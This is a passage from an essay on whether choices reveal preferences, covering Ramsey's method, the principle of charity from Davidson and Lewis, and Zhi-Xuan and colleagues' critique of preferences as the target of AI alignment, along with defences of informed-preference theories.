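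1. Find someone who prefers an apple to a pear, and an event E for which they don't mind whether they get the apple if E happens and the pear if it doesn't, or the other way round. If they maximise expected utility, they must think E has a probability of one half, since otherwise they would want the apple on the likelier side.
2. Give the apple a utility of 1 and the pear 0. If the person finds a plum exactly as good as the gamble on E, the plum has a utility of one half. Further gambles on E between the plum and the other fruits fix the points at one quarter and three quarters, and so on.
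3. Use these utilities to measure other beliefs. If the person finds "an apple if it rains, a pear if it doesn't" exactly as good as something with a utility of one quarter, they think the chance of rain is one in four.

Ramsey's method appears to derive a person's beliefs and desires from their choices alone, but it assumes that the person is trying to get what they want. Someone who always chose the option with the lowest expected utility would make the same choices as a maximiser whose utilities all had the opposite sign. An interpreter using the method would therefore get the minimiser's beliefs right but have all their desires backwards.

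Davidson and Lewis ruled out such cases with a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should prefer an account that makes the person largely reasonable. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about someone called Karl but nothing yet about his mind. In his version of the principle, we should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived his life, not just any that fit his behaviour. In 1983 Lewis gave the example of a person who might want a long life, or might want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Both desires could fit everything the person does, but we would expect a human being to have only the first.

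### Whether reasonableness is a discovery

Davidson thought that charity was a condition of interpretation, not something we find out about people. He compared it to measuring length. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If someone reported an exception, we would doubt their ruler before we doubted this principle, because without it numbers for length would mean nothing. Similarly, we could not attribute beliefs and desires to a creature whose behaviour made no sense under any assignment of them. Lewis, in a passage that Thoma quotes, likewise called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

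The comparison is convincing for reasonableness in general but not for every requirement economists set. When Dembo and colleagues found that most people in their experiment violated GARP, nobody concluded that those people had no preferences. People may need to be reasonable enough for others to interpret in order to have desires, but we still have to find out how reasonable they are and where they go wrong.

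Charity excludes the shopper who aims for the worst bundle, and it needs no new data to do so. Someone who thinks desires are real brain states may object that a principle of interpretation can't make such a shopper impossible. But if the shopper winced at each purchase, complained about the fruit and gave it away at the first opportunity, a charitable interpreter would have to make sense of this behaviour too, and might well decide that something was wrong with how the shopper chose. If the shopper instead enjoyed the fruit, recommended it to friends and missed it when it ran out, it is hard to see what the claim that they hated it would mean.

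The principle of charity is less helpful with ordinary mistakes. Someone who scrolls for an hour may want to, may lack self-control or may expect better clips. Each explanation describes a reasonably rational person, so charity gives little reason to prefer one over the others. It also depends on the interpreter's idea of what is reasonable, which may differ from the person's own.

Müller suggests that reasonableness could be something economists bring about, rather than a discovery or a condition. He notes that physicists sometimes have to make the objects their theory describes before they can apply it. Economists could do the same by persuading people to accept demand theory's standards of rationality, and the theory would be true of people who came to follow them. The theory's success would then depend partly on persuasion, and a close fit to the choices of people who had learned to be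 consistent would be poor evidence of what they valued beforehand.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific principle for machines that learn from people. The machine would assume that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and brainpower. Someone who acts from habit, for example, may be avoiding the effort of planning. The machine would also give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and it does rule out the possibility that people aim for the worst. But it does so by assuming that people use their brainpower to pursue what they want, which no record of choices could have established. Psychologists can test whether a particular bias saves effort, but those tests rely on Davidson's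 assumption.

### Values behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make a more radical claim about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They argue that preferences would be the wrong target even if a machine had perfect information about them. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the person's reasons, which usually involve richer concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. Suppose two people turn down the same job at a tobacco company, one because of what the company sells and the other because of the commute. A machine can't determine from the refusals alone which of them would want to hear about a similar job they could do from home.

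Observing more choices would distinguish these two people, but it would not answer a further objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that some values may have no common scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra $100 for moving would make moving the better option, but for many people it would not. No utility function can represent this attitude, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The person still has to stay or go, and an observer who sees them leave will record a preference they never had.

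Standard reward functions give a number to each action in each state, so they also cannot easily represent the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what someone said last week. A programmer can add the promise to the description of the state, or use a utility function that ranks whole histories. But a function over whole histories can fit any behaviour by giving the highest utility to whatever the person did, as the greedy explanation does for the pensioner's routine.

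Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately by each value they care about, then weighs the values against one another as far as they can, and then decides. The would-be emigrant might rank staying first for freedom and moving first for security, but be unable to weigh freedom against security. A machine that represented the stages separately could show the person that the choice is hard, whereas one with a single utility function would just pick an option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to teach a machine these concepts. They suggest that language models could supply some of the missing information, since they learn from human text how people use words such as "helpful".

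Many alignment researchers do not draw these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They warn that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. They also worry that replacing human judges with AI-generated data and AI judges may leave people fewer ways to contest which values a system acts on. They built on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique when they designed their review, so the review is not independent support for that critique. The review shows how researchers use the word "values", but a researcher who leaves the word undefined may still build a system that serves people well.

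Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead aim to meet the standards that suit its social role. A general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant by standards that everyone with a stake had negotiated and agreed on. Different systems would follow different standards, and nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one ranking. The assistant would not have to decide whether the scroller's real wish is the one at midnight or the one at breakfast. It might remind the scroller of the limit they had set and leave the decision to them, if that is what people agree a good assistant should do.

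Defenders of preferences can accept much of the criticism and still keep preferences as the target. Greaves and Lederman describe a man who wants to catch the 7pm train and prefers to leave home at 6pm, because he wrongly believes that leaving at 6.30 would make him late. Few people who think that welfare consists in satisfying preferences would count this preference. They can appeal instead to what he would prefer if he knew that leaving at 6.30 would get him there on time. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) describes the main rival theories as holding that things like friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. A machine that acted on such a theory might impose a life on someone who would reject it even with full information. Aiming at preferences protects people against this, and if preferences are total evaluations in Hausman's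 sense, they already reflect honesty, health and whatever else the person cares about.

The proposed alternative also seems to rely on preferences. People who negotiate a standard for assistants will argue for the standards they prefer, and an assistant can't help anyone without some idea of what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that these preferences help to settle what the assistant may do, or inform it about the person it is serving, but are not a quantity for it to maximise. This would make a machine behave differently, especially when a person's preferences conflict or change.

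The defence based on informed preferences gives up the claim that choices reveal all there is to know. The man's choice to leave at 6pm does not show what he would do with the right timetable, and nobody has complete information about every option they face. Only the strict behavioural view rules out any further fact about a person's values, because it treats a preference as nothing more than what someone chooses or would choose. For Hausman, and for Dietrich and List, there is such a fact whether or not anyone can discover it. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a person believes and wants, but such an interpreter would draw on the person's words and circumstances as well as their choices. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, even a complete list of someone's preferences could leave out why they hold them.
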